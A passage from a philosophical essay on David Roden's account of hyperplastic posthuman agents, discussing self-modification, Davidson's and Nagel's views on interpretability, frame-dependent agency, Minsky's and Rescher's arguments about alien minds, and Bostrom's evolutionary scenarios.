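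He answers that an exhaustive search is only one way to solve a problem, and he compares the hyperagent's task with one that humans can do, which is making their beliefs fit together. *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1998) defines this task precisely. Some pairs of beliefs support each other and others conflict, and each link has a weight. The thinker divides the beliefs into those to accept and those to reject. A supporting link is satisfied if both beliefs are accepted or both are rejected, and a conflicting link is satisfied if one is accepted and the other is rejected. The most coherent division satisfies links with the greatest total weight.

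For example, the belief that the butler did it conflicts with the belief that he was in Paris, while the belief that his train ticket is genuine supports the one about Paris. Accepting the beliefs about Paris and the ticket and rejecting the one about his guilt satisfies both links. But n beliefs can be divided into accepted and rejected in 2ⁿ ways. For 300 beliefs, far fewer than anyone has, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ ways.

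Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that the coherence problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and a problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. The proof uses Max-Cut, a known NP-hard problem in which the task is to divide a network of points into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. If we treat each point as a belief and each line as a conflict of equal weight, the most coherent division of the beliefs is also the best cut, so a polynomial-time method for the coherence problem would also solve Max-Cut in polynomial time.

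Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody had proved it when Roden wrote. People still keep their beliefs reasonably coherent, so Roden concludes that the brain doesn't search through every combination and may use some other algorithm, and that a hyperagent might do the same.

This reasoning is too hasty. If P and NP differ, no algorithm finds the most coherent division in polynomial time in every case. The brain must be doing something less demanding, such as settling for a good division or coping only with cases that happen to be easy. In *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*, van Rooij and Wright find conceptual confusions in Thagard and Verbeurgt's account of how people reach reasonable conclusions. A shortcut that often misses the most coherent division does not compute it, and any account of this kind has to deal with that. Humans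 therefore manage their beliefs without solving the hard problem.

A hyperagent might get by too, but its mistakes could be more serious. People live for years with contradictory beliefs, whereas a bad rearrangement might kill the agent at once. However, the agent needs only a workable arrangement, not the best one, and it already has one when it starts. With 60 parts there are 1,770 ways to swap two of them, and a computer could check them all almost instantly if each were easy to check. Nobody has shown that finding a survivable change is NP-hard, so the figure of 10⁸¹ has little bearing on an agent that changes gradually.

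But gradual change weakens the case for uninterpretability. If the agent changes itself a little at a time and tests each result, what it learns from one change will often hold for the next, contrary to step 5. An agent that jumped between unrelated designs would be much harder to interpret, and it would also face something closer to the enormous search. A gradual hyperagent could still become very strange after thousands of small changes. But observers who had followed every change might still understand it, much as each generation understands its parents' speech although the language becomes unrecognisable over a thousand years.

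Checking a change can also be harder than Roden's sum suggests. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether any given computer program will eventually stop. If the hyperagent is a program, it therefore cannot have a test that correctly determines, for every conceivable version of itself, whether that version will halt. It could make only those changes it can prove safe. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, a theoretical design from 2003, similarly rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. But the hyperagent would then have to reject many changes that were in fact safe, so it would not be fully hyperplastic.

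### A self-model that has to include itself

Roden raises another difficulty, which he does not claim to have solved. The hyperagent's self-model is part of the hyperagent. If the model cannot represent itself, the agent needs a second model to represent the first, a third to represent the second, and so on, in an endless computation that no agent could complete.

He suggests two ways to avoid the regress. The agent could keep its self-model separate from the parts it modifies, but then it could not alter every part of itself and would not be hyperplastic by his definition. The other way is to show that a self-model can represent itself. A static description can do this. Programmers have written short programs that print their own complete code by using one piece of text as both instructions and data. It is harder for the agent to predict its own behaviour, because a simulation of every step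 of its present activity would have to include the simulation itself, and the regress would return. The agent would have to predict itself in outline, or simulate a changed version that was not running the same simulation.

AI researchers have met a related regress in practice. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses Roden's word for programs that edit their own procedure for making edits. In earlier systems, a fixed program improved another program, so the fixed program's design limited the improvements it could make. Adding a third program to improve the fixed one only moves the limit to the third. Zhang and colleagues instead combine the part that performs tasks and the part that makes changes in a single program, which can rewrite both.

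The system picks an earlier version of the program from an archive, favouring versions that scored well and have produced few working offspring. That version modifies itself, and the system tests the result and adds it to the archive, without trying to predict the effects of the edit. Over many rounds the programs got better at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. They also acquired better ways of improving themselves, such as keeping a lasting memory and tracking their own performance. People could read these edits and say what they were for. The improvements still helped when the researchers moved them to grading mathematics solutions.

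These programs are far from hyperplastic. In the main experiments they could not alter the large AI model they ran on, the tests that scored them or the rule for choosing which version to modify next. A failed edit ruined only one version, because it could not damage the archive or the tests. A hyperplastic agent could protect itself in the same way by keeping copies of its earlier designs, as long as something it had not rewritten could still detect a failure and restore one of them.

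## Whether an agent nobody could recognise makes sense

Roden argues that no human could interpret a hyperplastic agent. Many philosophers would reply that the idea of a mind nobody could ever identify as one is confused. If they are right, we can rule out the most alien posthumans without looking for evidence.

### Davidson on languages nobody could translate

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) attacked the idea that people, cultures or historical periods might have conceptual schemes, or ways of thinking, so different that the thoughts in one have no counterpart in another. He noticed that people who describe alien schemes do so in their own language. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, claimed that Hopi metaphysics was too alien to match up with English, yet he explained in English what Hopi sentences mean.

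Davidson made the idea more precise by identifying a scheme with a language, or with a set of languages that speakers can translate into one another. A completely alien scheme would then be a language that nobody could translate into ours. One quick way to dismiss this possibility is to say that any evidence that we could not interpret an activity would also be evidence that the activity was not speech. If a machine flashed its lights in complicated patterns and every attempt to translate them failed, the failures would seem to count against there being any language to translate. Davidson accepted this conclusion but wanted an argument for it, because he thought that simply asserting it made translatability part of the definition of a language.

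He considers what else could make something a language. Philosophers who believe in schemes usually say that a scheme organises the world or experience, or that it fits them. But organising something means arranging its parts, and a person told to organise a closet without arranging the shoes and shirts in it would be baffled. A language that organises the world must therefore pick out things in it, and we can explain how its groupings differ from ours only if we recognise many of the same things. The idea of organising can therefore make sense of a few untranslatable words, but not of a whole untranslatable language.

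As for fitting experience, Davidson argued that a theory that fits all possible evidence is just a true theory. An alien scheme would then be a body of sentences that are largely true but that we cannot translate. He thought nobody understands truth well enough, apart from translation, to make sense of this. He relied on a test devised by the logician Alfred Tarski, which requires a theory of truth for a language to imply, for every sentence s of that language, a statement of the form:

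s is true if and only if p

Here p is a translation of s into the language of the theory. A theory in English about German must imply that "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. If s has no translation, we have nothing to put in place of p.

Partial failures of translation don't establish radical differences either. If a friend points at a ketch and calls it a yawl, he may have misjudged the position of its rear mast, or he may use the word "yawl" differently. An interpreter has to choose between these explanations while assuming that the speaker is right about most things. Davidson thought no general principle could determine whether the difference lay in the speaker's beliefs or his concepts. He concluded that we could never judge that others had concepts or beliefs radically different from ours. But he denied that all speakers share one conceptual scheme, because if it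 makes no sense to call schemes different, it makes no sense to call them the same. His argument therefore doesn't supply a list of features that every posthuman mind must have.

Davidson's appeal to Tarski is the weakest part of his argument. Tarski's test specifies what a theory of truth stated in English must imply, but it doesn't show that a sentence needs an English translation to be true. Nobody could have translated a modern physics textbook into the English of 1400 without first adding a great deal to the language. Davidson could allow for such growth by claiming only that every language can be translated into some language humans could come to speak. But nobody knows how far human languages could grow, so we couldn't tell which posthuman languages this claim would rule out.

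### What an observer could tell

In *Racionalne životinje*, a translation of his essay "Rational Animals", Davidson makes the related assumption that an observer in good conditions can tell what an agent believes, wants and intends. Roden calls this the observability assumption. Davidson says he is not arguing for it, but he tries to separate it from stronger doctrines. It requires only that enough information about what a creature does, and would do, support correct conclusions about its beliefs. It doesn't reduce beliefs to behaviour or require anyone to be able to list the evidence that would establish a particular thought. It also allows for other ways to know about thoughts, since people usually know what they themselves believe without watching what they do.

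Even with this assumption, observers can be wrong. Davidson imagines someone who explains a heat-seeking missile's path by saying that it wants to destroy an aircraft. The observer may be justified but is mistaken, because a missile has nothing like a thinking creature's range of behaviour. A better explanation appeals to what its designers wanted. People who failed to recognise a posthuman would make the opposite mistake, taking a thinker for a thing without thoughts, and Davidson gives no reason to think that humans could always get into a good enough position to correct it.

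Another of his examples shows how much an observer may depend on familiar behaviour. The philosopher Donald Weiss imagined Arthur, a dog-like creature from another planet who has no language and lives alone on Earth while people watch him through a one-way mirror. Arthur finds a new metal, heats it and fails to hammer it into shape. He paces, then sits still for fifteen minutes, staring ahead. Then he jumps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss thought this was strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson objected to the loaded words in Weiss's description but agreed that if Arthur had been surprised, he must have had beliefs.

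Arthur is easy to interpret because he paces and sits as a puzzled person might, and because he wants something people also want. If he had solved his problem over three hundred years, through slow changes in his own chemistry, the people at the mirror might not have noticed anything to interpret, but longer-lived observers with better instruments might have.

It therefore matters whose observations count. Davidson refers only to an observer, but Roden, in his 2025 chapter in Schussler's collection, tells readers to take this as "human observer". If any possible observer will do, a posthuman that only other posthumans could understand satisfies the assumption. The human version is more restrictive and fits Davidson's arguments about translation into our own language, but it needs more support. Davidson's claim that beliefs are connected with behaviour makes it plausible that every believer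 behaves in some sufficiently complex pattern, but it doesn't follow that a human could detect every such pattern. For example, a well-encrypted message has definite content but looks like noise to anyone without the key.

### Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel challenged Davidson's position in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), calling it a form of idealism, meaning the view that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of or have evidence for. Nagel was a realist. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2019) describes the core of such realism as the idea that "we are contained in a world that transcends our minds". It adds that Nagel thought people could never detach themselves completely from their own nature, so their understanding of that world would always have limits.

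Nagel asks us to imagine a species whose members all have a permanent mental age of nine. They can talk about much of what we talk about, but they could never understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. If one of them suggested that the world contains things none of them could ever conceive of, he would be right, and a philosopher among them who said the idea made no sense would be wrong. Nagel thinks we may be related to some other possible beings as these people are to us. This could be true even if we couldn't describe what we were missing.

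The online note *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist* replies that people may be able to put a truth into words without being able to understand it. The permanent nine-year-olds might know every word in the sentence "some infinite collections are larger than others" and still be unable to understand it. Similarly, our language might be able to express every truth even if we could never understand some of them. Davidson could then accept that the world has features we cannot conceive of.

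This reply defends Davidson against the charge of idealism, but it makes his argument less useful for setting limits on posthumans. English might in principle express every thought a posthuman had, but in sentences so long or intricate that no human could follow them. Its language would then be translatable, even though nobody could interpret it in practice.

Nagel's example supports the possibility of thoughts beyond human understanding. If the permanent nine-year-olds met ordinary adults, they would not understand some of the adults' thoughts, but they would easily see that the adults were thinking and acting. The example therefore doesn't establish Roden's later suggestion that there could be agents humans could not recognise as agents at all.

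### Enhancing an agent until nobody can read it

In 2025 Roden tried to turn the observability assumption against itself. He set beside it a principle he calls Recursive Improvement, which says that if you enhance the agency of any agent, the result is also an agent. His argument, written out in steps, is:

1. An ordinary human is an agent.
2. Enhancing an agent's agency always produces an agent.
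3. So any number of enhancements will produce an agent.
4. Enough enhancement could produce a hyperplastic agent whose beliefs and desires no human could identify, even in ideal conditions.
5. By the observability assumption, something whose beliefs and desires no human could identify even then is not an agent.
6. So the same being both is and is not an agent.

Roden thinks both principles may come from the everyday understanding of what an agent is. If they do, that understanding supports conflicting principles and cannot limit what posthumans might be. He claims only that Recursive Improvement is no worse a hunch than the observability assumption. In Schussler, he asks what makes humans so special that every agent must be recognisable to them as an agent.

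Recursive Improvement sounds obvious because of the phrase "enhance the agency". If a change enhances something's agency only when it leaves that thing an agent, the principle is true by definition. A follower of Davidson can then accept it and avoid the contradiction by saying that whichever change made the being permanently unreadable was not an enhancement. If enhancement means only increasing some capacity, such as the capacity to redesign oneself, the principle may be false. Increasing the capacity might eventually end the being's agency, just as tightening a guitar string raises its pitch until the string snaps.

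Davidson considered a similar chain in his essay on conceptual schemes. We might be able to translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians might be able to translate Plutonian, although nobody could translate Plutonian directly into English. Enough small differences would add up to a language completely alien to us. Davidson replied that we would have to ask how we knew the Saturnians were translating Plutonian, since our only evidence would be our translation of what they told us.

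But this doubt doesn't always justify rejecting the report. If people had traded and done science with Saturnians for centuries, they would have good reason to believe what the Saturnians said about Plutonian, much as someone who cannot follow a proof can reasonably believe mathematicians who have checked it. A series of enhanced agents could likewise give humans good indirect evidence that the last in the series was an agent, if each could understand the next and explain some of what it learned to the one before. This is a better objection to the human version of the observability assumption than Recursive Improvement is, but it doesn't apply to an agent that nothing else could interpret.

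Step 4 also depends on the disputed claim that nobody could infer a hyperplastic agent's mental states from its physical ones. And even if the concept of agency were contradictory, that would not show that there are no limits on agents. When mathematicians found contradictions in the early idea that any condition defines a set, they adopted more careful rules about which sets exist. A contradiction in the concept of agency would similarly be a reason to distrust conclusions drawn from the concept until someone had repaired it.

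### From interpretable aliens to agents without criteria

Roden had earlier been much more optimistic about understanding posthumans. In the 2013 paper he called an utterly incomprehensible being a "radical alien" and argued that there were no grounds for thinking posthumans would be like this. He reasoned that if humans were necessarily unable to understand some being, that inability would be part of a human cognitive essence. Since he rejected such essences, he concluded that there was no definite set of things humans could not interpret. It might still turn out that no unaltered human could understand some posthumans, but this would depend on how those posthumans had come about.

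He even thought the technology that produced posthumans might also produce interpreters, who could think both in sentences and in some posthuman medium and explain each side to the other. "Posthuman Studies" might become a practical field of research. In Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, scholars called applied theologians study godlike posthumans from observatories at the edge of the Milky Way.

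The argument from essences is unconvincing. Dogs cannot learn calculus, whether or not there is a dog essence. Human brains might have a similar limit that evolution happened to give them and no amount of study would remove. Rejecting essences shows at most that the limit is not necessary, since a different brain might not have it.

By 2016 Roden had come to think that some possible posthumans might be uninterpretable in effect, and that some might be radical aliens. This was partly a change of emphasis, since he had always allowed that humans might fail to understand posthumans in practice. But he had previously denied that there were any grounds for expecting radical aliens.

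In 2018, Roden went further by asking what self-maintenance, which his account of agency required, would mean for something with no fixed boundary, temperature or way of working. A hyperplastic agent might keep nothing constant except its ability to change. If self-maintenance could take any form, it would no longer help identify agents. Roden concluded that the disconnection thesis has no criteria for identifying a disconnection, and that even the distinction between wide humans and posthumans breaks down.

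This makes the discarded mobile phone a problem again. Without any criterion of agency, Roden can no longer explain why the phone isn't an agent, or why someone would be wrong to insist that it is an agent of a kind nobody could recognise.

### The 2018 dilemma

Roden presents the difficulty as a conversation between Scylla and Charybdis, two sea monsters from Greek myth. Scylla holds that some agents are unrecognisable, so the concept of an agent applies to more things than we could ever identify. Charybdis finds this absurd because she doesn't see how a concept could cover things nobody could apply it to. In her view, to be an agent is to be recognisable as one, so hyperplastic beings are not agents.

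Roden thinks neither answer is satisfactory. If Charybdis is right, someone has to explain who does the recognising. He had already argued against Brandom that philosophers have no general account of what an interpreter is. They could say at most that agents are whatever we call agents, given our practices, which helps little in thinking about a future where humans and their practices may be gone.

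Charybdis's complaint rests on confusing what a word means with how people check whether it applies. There are infinitely many prime numbers, so some are too large for anyone ever to write down or test. They are still prime, because a prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, and this definition doesn't depend on what people can check. Similarly, there may be stars so far away that their light will never reach us.

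A word can also apply to unrecognised cases when nobody has a definition. People used the word "gold" long before chemists discovered what gold is, and they sometimes failed to recognise gold in an ore. The ore still contained gold, because it contained the same stuff as the samples they already had. In each of these cases, a definition or a shared nature connects the unrecognised examples with the familiar ones.

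Scylla needs a connection of this kind for agents. Functional autonomy, which was part of Roden's earlier account of agency, could provide it, since a system could have it while working too slowly or too strangely for any human to notice. But once Roden doubts that agents must maintain themselves in any definite sense, he can no longer say what an unrecognised agent shares with a familiar one, and Scylla's position becomes obscure.

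### Whether a theory with no limits says anything

Critics can press this point by arguing that the claim "there could be posthumans" is empty. A claim is informative because it excludes possibilities, as the claim that a friend is in Paris excludes her being in Rome. If a posthuman might have any structure or none, and might not even maintain itself, then saying that there could be posthumans seems to exclude nothing.

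Roden answers with a method he calls subtraction, in which we describe something we have no access to only by "the form of its inaccessibility". He argues that we should work out how much anyone could know about posthumans in advance before saying what they are like. He thinks we could know only that, to count as posthuman, they must be disconnected from human society.

He compares this with the philosopher Alain Badiou's use of generic sets. No description available within a suitable model of set theory picks out a generic set, but mathematicians working outside the model can define exactly what it means to escape every such description and prove that a generic set exists. Nobody has a similar position from which to define what it means for an agent to escape every human test, or to prove that such an agent exists.

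Roden also draws on the French philosophers Jacques Derrida and François Laruelle. Derrida argued that a word's meaning depends partly on future uses that no existing rule settles, and Roden thinks of disconnection as similarly open to what happens next. Laruelle described what he called the Real as already cut off from thought. He held that people can use it but cannot interpret it.

In a post on the Synthetic Zero blog, Roden adopts Laruelle's method but rejects his identification of the Real with the human, because disconnection or extinction could remove humans altogether. He treats disconnection as an operation that gets its meaning from particular cases of carrying it out. In 2018 he tentatively suggested that it might work like a Twitter hashtag, which people can use without first defining it and which covers whatever posts they attach to it.

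The comparison with a hashtag also raises a problem. A post belongs under a hashtag because someone typed the hashtag, which is easy to check, but nothing similar makes an event a disconnection. If one engineer builds a machine that leaves human society and another builds a toaster, we need a reason to say that only the first has carried out the operation. Appealing to independent agency would bring back the criteria Roden had given up, but without that appeal there seems to be no reason to exclude the toaster.

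Some versions of unbounded posthumanism avoid this emptiness. Speculative posthumanism uses functional autonomy as its test of agency, which excludes phones and toasters but leaves open whether posthumans would speak, reflect or feel anything. Its claim that humans know no further conditions for agency in advance also has content, because a sound proof that every agent must use language would refute it.

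### Agency relative to a frame

A proposal from AI research offers a different way to deal with the dilemma. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first making certain choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from a common account on which an agent is a separate individual, produces its own actions, has goals and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that each of these features depends on a choice:

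- Where an agent ends depends on where the observer draws the boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr noted that a stick in someone's hand may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings.
- Whether a system produces its own actions depends on which variables an observer includes in a model of causes and effects.
- Whether it has a goal depends on what counts as a meaningful one. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° would fit the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock would fit the goal of rolling downhill.
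- Whether it adapts depends on which changes in behaviour count. A program that always gives the same response to the same input adapts if any change of output is enough, but not if adapting means changing its rule.

The point about goals has some mathematical support from inverse reinforcement learning, the task of working out from a system's behaviour what reward it is trying to obtain. If every outcome has a reward of zero, every action is equally good, so any behaviour is consistent with that reward. Behaviour alone therefore cannot determine a system's goal, and researchers have to add another principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

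Abel and colleagues give no formal definition of a frame, but some notation helps apply their idea to Roden's dilemma. Let A(x, F) mean that x is an agent relative to frame F, and let H be the set of frames that humans could use. An agent that humans could not recognise would be an x for which A(x, F) is true for some frame F, but for none in H. This is not contradictory. Charybdis requires that anything that is an agent relative to some frame is also an agent relative to a frame in H. That is a claim about how far human ways of thinking reach, and it needs evidence or argument.

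But the notation achieves this only if some frames are better than others. If every frame is acceptable, people can choose one in which a rock or a discarded phone counts as an agent. They could do the same for any posthuman, however alien, so no agent would be unrecognisable and recognising one would be worthless. Some principle is needed to exclude silly frames, and Abel and colleagues leave open what it should be. They suggest preferring frames that help to predict or explain behaviour, an idea they take from Dennett. But a frame that is useless to humans might be very useful to a posthuman, so the question of whose predictions matter would arise again.

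The examples show that reasonable observers could disagree about whether a thermostat or a simple program is an agent, but they don't establish that agency depends on an arbitrary choice in every case. An adult planning a holiday might count as an agent relative to every frame anyone had good reason to adopt. In physics, an object's velocity depends on a frame of reference, but physicists have exact rules for converting measurements between frames and can identify quantities that stay the same in all of them. Abel and colleagues have no such rules for agency yet. Such rules might reveal something that holds in all acceptable frames, which could turn out to be a general condition on agency.

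### Not knowing any limits and there being none

Roden's writings contain two claims that are easy to confuse. The modest thesis is about knowledge:

> There is no substantive condition that humans now know every agent must meet.

The strong thesis is about agents themselves:

> There is no substantive condition that every agent meets.

The word "substantive" excludes trivial conditions, such as being an agent. The strong thesis implies the modest one, because nobody can know that every agent meets a condition that some agents don't meet. But the modest thesis could be true even if the strong one is false, since there might be conditions that nobody has discovered.

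In 2018 Roden stated the strong thesis, writing that unbounded posthumanism denies there is any theory of agency "that could apply to all agents". In 2025 he said only that we cannot know whether conditions such as being conscious or being a person apply to posthumans. This is weaker than the strong thesis but stronger than the modest one, because people may later learn what they don't know now. To show that people can never know whether these conditions apply, Roden would have to rule out every future argument as well as answer the existing ones.

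The strong thesis is also very hard to support. To show that agents need not meet some condition, a philosopher has to describe something that fails to meet it and explain why it is still an agent. That explanation must rely on some idea of what makes a thing an agent. If the philosopher then says that agents need not fit that idea either, the example loses its support. Unrecognisable agents cannot serve as examples, because nobody could establish that they were agents. The strong thesis might still be true, but arguments for it tend to undermine the concept of agency they depend on.

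Davidson's arguments weaken the modest thesis much less. They may show that nobody could have direct evidence of a completely untranslatable language, but they don't show that every posthuman would have a language, or that humans could interpret every mind. The modest thesis also doesn't require anyone to identify an unrecognisable agent. Its proponents can use functional autonomy as a working definition without deciding whether posthumans would have beliefs, selves or experiences. The thesis also allows for scientists to discover conditions that philosophical reflection on agency has missed.

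## What evolution and physics imply for any intelligent being

People who write about extraterrestrials have long argued over which features every intelligent being would share, and some of their arguments apply to posthumans. But an alien's ancestors would probably have evolved without a designer, whereas people, machines or other posthumans might design a posthuman. Arguments based on scarce time and materials therefore apply to posthumans more easily than arguments based on natural selection.

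### Minsky's small machines

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1985) argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* that humans and cooperative aliens would be able to converse because they would think in similar ways. He gave two reasons for this similarity, which he called economics and sparseness.

Every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, and some ways of thinking make much better use of them. A scene with 50 features contains 2⁵⁰ combinations of features, about a quadrillion. A creature that remembered only whole scenes would hardly ever meet the same one twice, so it could not learn from experience. It could learn if it divided scenes into objects that recur in other scenes. For this reason, Minsky thought intelligent aliens would break problems into smaller ones, look for causes, remember past solutions and make plans, as we do. He also expected them to have something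 like embedded clauses, which let a thinker treat one thought as part of another.

Sparseness is the idea that simple processes with similar results tend to be identical. Minsky's evidence came from Turing machines, imaginary computers that read and write symbols according to a finite set of rules. He and his student Daniel Bobrow examined the first few thousand, starting with those that had the fewest rules. Some machines stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols longer by one. Minsky concluded that counting in a slightly different way would require a far more complicated machine, so an evolving mind would find ordinary counting first.

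He also asked readers to try leaving the number 4 out of arithmetic. Two plus two must then equal something else. If it equals 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once all the sums work again, only the names of the numbers have changed.

The survey shows that counting appears early in one list of simple programs, but the order depends partly on the notation, and a different kind of simple machine might produce a different list. Minsky tested only arithmetic. He suspected that objects, causes and goals were equally hard to avoid, and he called his arguments "very weak". He conceded that they might hold only for the early stages of mental evolution, when beings still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world. Posthumans might pass through those stages quickly, since they would start with everything human technology had achieved.

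In Minsky's essay, an imaginary critic asks whether storms and streams might be intelligent in their own ways. Minsky replies that calling them intelligent is pointless if nobody can say what the similarity is. Stephen Wolfram argues the opposite in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*. His Principle of Computational Equivalence holds that almost any process that isn't obviously simple is as computationally sophisticated as any other. On this view, swirling patterns on a distant planet are examples of intelligence as much as anything on Earth. Even if Wolfram is right about computation, nobody has identified anything the swirls are trying to do, so we can learn little about agents from his principle. It does suggest that a system could match the human brain in computational sophistication without otherwise resembling it.

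### One world and many sciences

The astronomer Carl Sagan and others expected aliens to share our mathematics and physics, because the same laws hold everywhere. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher named this the "one world, one science" argument and rejected it. In *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science*, Rescher (1987) argued that science results from an interaction between nature and its investigators. Aliens would investigate the same world, but their science could differ from ours in formulation, subject matter and concepts.

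Intelligent creatures living in a dark ocean under a thick sheet of ice might know far more than we do about currents and pressure, and never ask about stars. Their results would differ from ours because they would have answered different questions. They might also use different concepts to study the same subject. Human physicists can calculate a planet's path from the forces acting on it, or by finding the path for which a quantity called the action is stationary. Both methods give the same answer, and a being who knew only the second might have no concept of force.

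In *Extraterrestrial Science*, Rescher adds that intelligent beings need not develop science at all, and that we probably could not understand the science of remote aliens. In *Do aliens do physics?*, the physicist Daniel Whiteson (2026) suggests that aliens might understand time and causality differently, and that their technology might not depend on theory. Human history gives this last idea some support. Literary Hub's *What If Aliens Don’t Actually Do Science?* recounts how philosophers spent thousands of years thinking and arguing about how the world works without testing their ideas much.

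Minsky's essay offers a good reply to the suggestion that a posthuman could have technology without theory. Birds fly without a theory of flight, but evolution took about a trillion bird-years to produce them, whereas humans took only hundreds of person-years to work out how to fly. Technology without theory is therefore possible but develops slowly. A posthuman that had to solve new problems quickly would need something that served the same purpose as theory, though perhaps in a form no human would recognise.

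Minsky and Rescher also disagree less than they appear to. Minsky's strongest example is arithmetic, while Rescher writes about natural science, and Minsky expected sparseness to fail for complicated ideas with many variants. Any being that launches a spacecraft has to predict the craft's motion correctly. This constrains the being's predictions much more than its concepts, so humans might be able to check a posthuman's results without understanding how it reached them.

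### What natural selection predicts

Natural selection takes place wherever individuals vary, offspring inherit the variations, and some variations lead to more offspring than others. It doesn't require DNA, carbon or a planet like Earth. Biologists know of no other process that can produce the appearance of design without a designer, so they expect any alien much more complicated than a replicating molecule to have evolved by natural selection or to have been made by something that did.

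Evolutionary theory also supports a limited prediction about complex aliens. Some of the largest increases in complexity on Earth happened when things that had reproduced separately began to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into genomes, cells into bodies, and insects into colonies. Biologists call these events major transitions. Since selection normally favours whatever copies itself at others' expense, a transition needs something that removes the conflict between the parts. In an animal, all the cells descend from one fertilised egg and so share its genes. A skin cell that dies for the body still helps copies of its own genes reach the next generation. Complex aliens should likewise consist of parts within parts, with something at each level that stops the parts from competing. This prediction concerns their structure and leaves open whether they would think, and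 how.

The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum predicts much more. He regards evolution as a universal law, like gravity, according to Quanta Magazine's *Arik Kershenbaum on Why Alien Life May Be Like Life on Earth* (2021). His evidence is convergence, in which unrelated lineages evolve similar solutions to similar problems. Overcoming Bias' *A Zoologist’s Guide to Our Past* quotes a passage from his book in which life develops movement, then social behaviour, communication, intelligence and language, and finally complex technology. He writes of the last step that it is "hard to see how any other outcome is possible".

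Convergent evolution supports some steps in this sequence better than others. Eye-like organs have evolved at least 40 times on Earth, which is good evidence that animals on other bright planets would have them too. Spacecraft and language with the full power of human speech have each appeared only once. A single case can't show that an outcome is nearly inevitable, especially when the people assessing it would not exist if it hadn't happened.

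Kershenbaum also says, in the University of Cambridge's *The Zoologist's Guide*, that we could justifiably call aliens human if they had intelligence, language, culture and a society like ours. They would still not be wide humans in Roden's sense, because they would resemble members of the human system without belonging to it.

### Beings that design themselves

Kershenbaum also considers designed life. In Nautilus' *How Intelligent Could Life Be Without Natural Selection?*, he imagines an alien civilisation that seeds an empty planet with intelligent robots. The aliens give the robots the foresight that nature lacks, so that they can bypass natural selection.

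The prediction about parts within parts would not apply to such robots. A robot's arm has no ancestors that reproduced on their own, so its designer has no inherited conflict of interests to remove. Arguments from convergence would not apply either, because a designer could give the robots features that no sequence of small, useful steps would produce.

Selection could still start again among the robots themselves. Suppose they build copies of themselves, and one robot in a million has a design that makes its kind multiply 1 per cent faster in each round of copying. After t rounds, the ratio of the faster kind to the slower kind is:

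R(t) = 10⁻⁶ × 1.01ᵗ

The ratio reaches 1 after about 1,390 rounds. If a round took a day, the two kinds would be equally common in less than four years, and soon afterwards the faster kind would make up nearly the whole population. The result is the same whether the difference began as a copying error or a deliberate choice, as long as the copies inherit it. Foresight alone would not prevent this. The robots would have to keep every copy identical, limit how many copies anyone could make, or stop making them.

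A fatal change could end a single hyperplastic agent that never copied itself, but there would be no population in which one design could replace another. We can therefore infer much more from selection about societies of posthumans than about a solitary one.

Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* extends the evolutionary account in another direction by treating the emergence of AI as a major transition. The comparison is incomplete so far, since people can still reproduce without AI systems. If it became complete, humans and machines would need each other to continue, like the cells of one body. Disconnection would then be less likely, and the machines would belong to the wide human more securely than they do now.

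### Competition without consciousness or play

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes how selection among designed minds could eliminate consciousness. In one of his scenarios, people copy minds onto computers, and the copies compete for work and spend their earnings on making more copies of themselves. To save money, they hand over more and more of their thinking to standard modules, each of which makes them a little more efficient. Eventually combinations of modules do everything, and the advanced society that results may contain no conscious beings.

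In his other scenario, the workers remain conscious but give up play, humour, art and most of what makes life enjoyable. Humans may have evolved some of these activities partly as displays, since an inventive joke or a difficult dance is a hard-to-fake sign of health and intelligence. If an employer could inspect a mind's code or test record directly, the displays would no longer be useful. Minds that spent time on them would make fewer copies of themselves than minds that only worked.

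Stross's Economics 2.0, the software economy that trades too fast for conscious humans, illustrates the first outcome. In Roden's account, it replaces first-person experience with a "journal file" of bids and requests, and it pulverises inhabited planets to put the material to more "productive" use. Enhanced people become as redundant as unenhanced ones.

Kershenbaum and Bostrom both start from natural selection but reach opposite conclusions. Kershenbaum expects it to produce social beings with language wherever conditions allow. Bostrom points out that the conditions could change. Human feelings and pastimes were useful to animals that couldn't edit their brains or read one another's. Among minds that can do both, selection may favour beings much less like us.

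Bostrom presented his scenarios as possibilities and described a way to avoid them, in which a single decision-making power at the highest level, a "singleton", restrains competition. Even without a singleton, the second scenario isn't inevitable. A mind that valued play could postpone it and copy itself as fast as its rivals until the competition was over. It would lose play for good only if the competition never ended, or if it stopped valuing play in the meantime.

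The first scenario can happen only if consciousness has some disadvantage and can be separated from the abilities that win contracts. If planning and negotiating well enough makes any system conscious, selection for those abilities will also preserve consciousness. There is some reason to expect minds very different from ours to be conscious. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that we may assume aliens are conscious if their behaviour seems sophisticated, since otherwise humans would be inexplicably lucky to be conscious. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, they also argue that consciousness could arise in different physical materials, so a mind would not necessarily lose it by becoming nonbiological.

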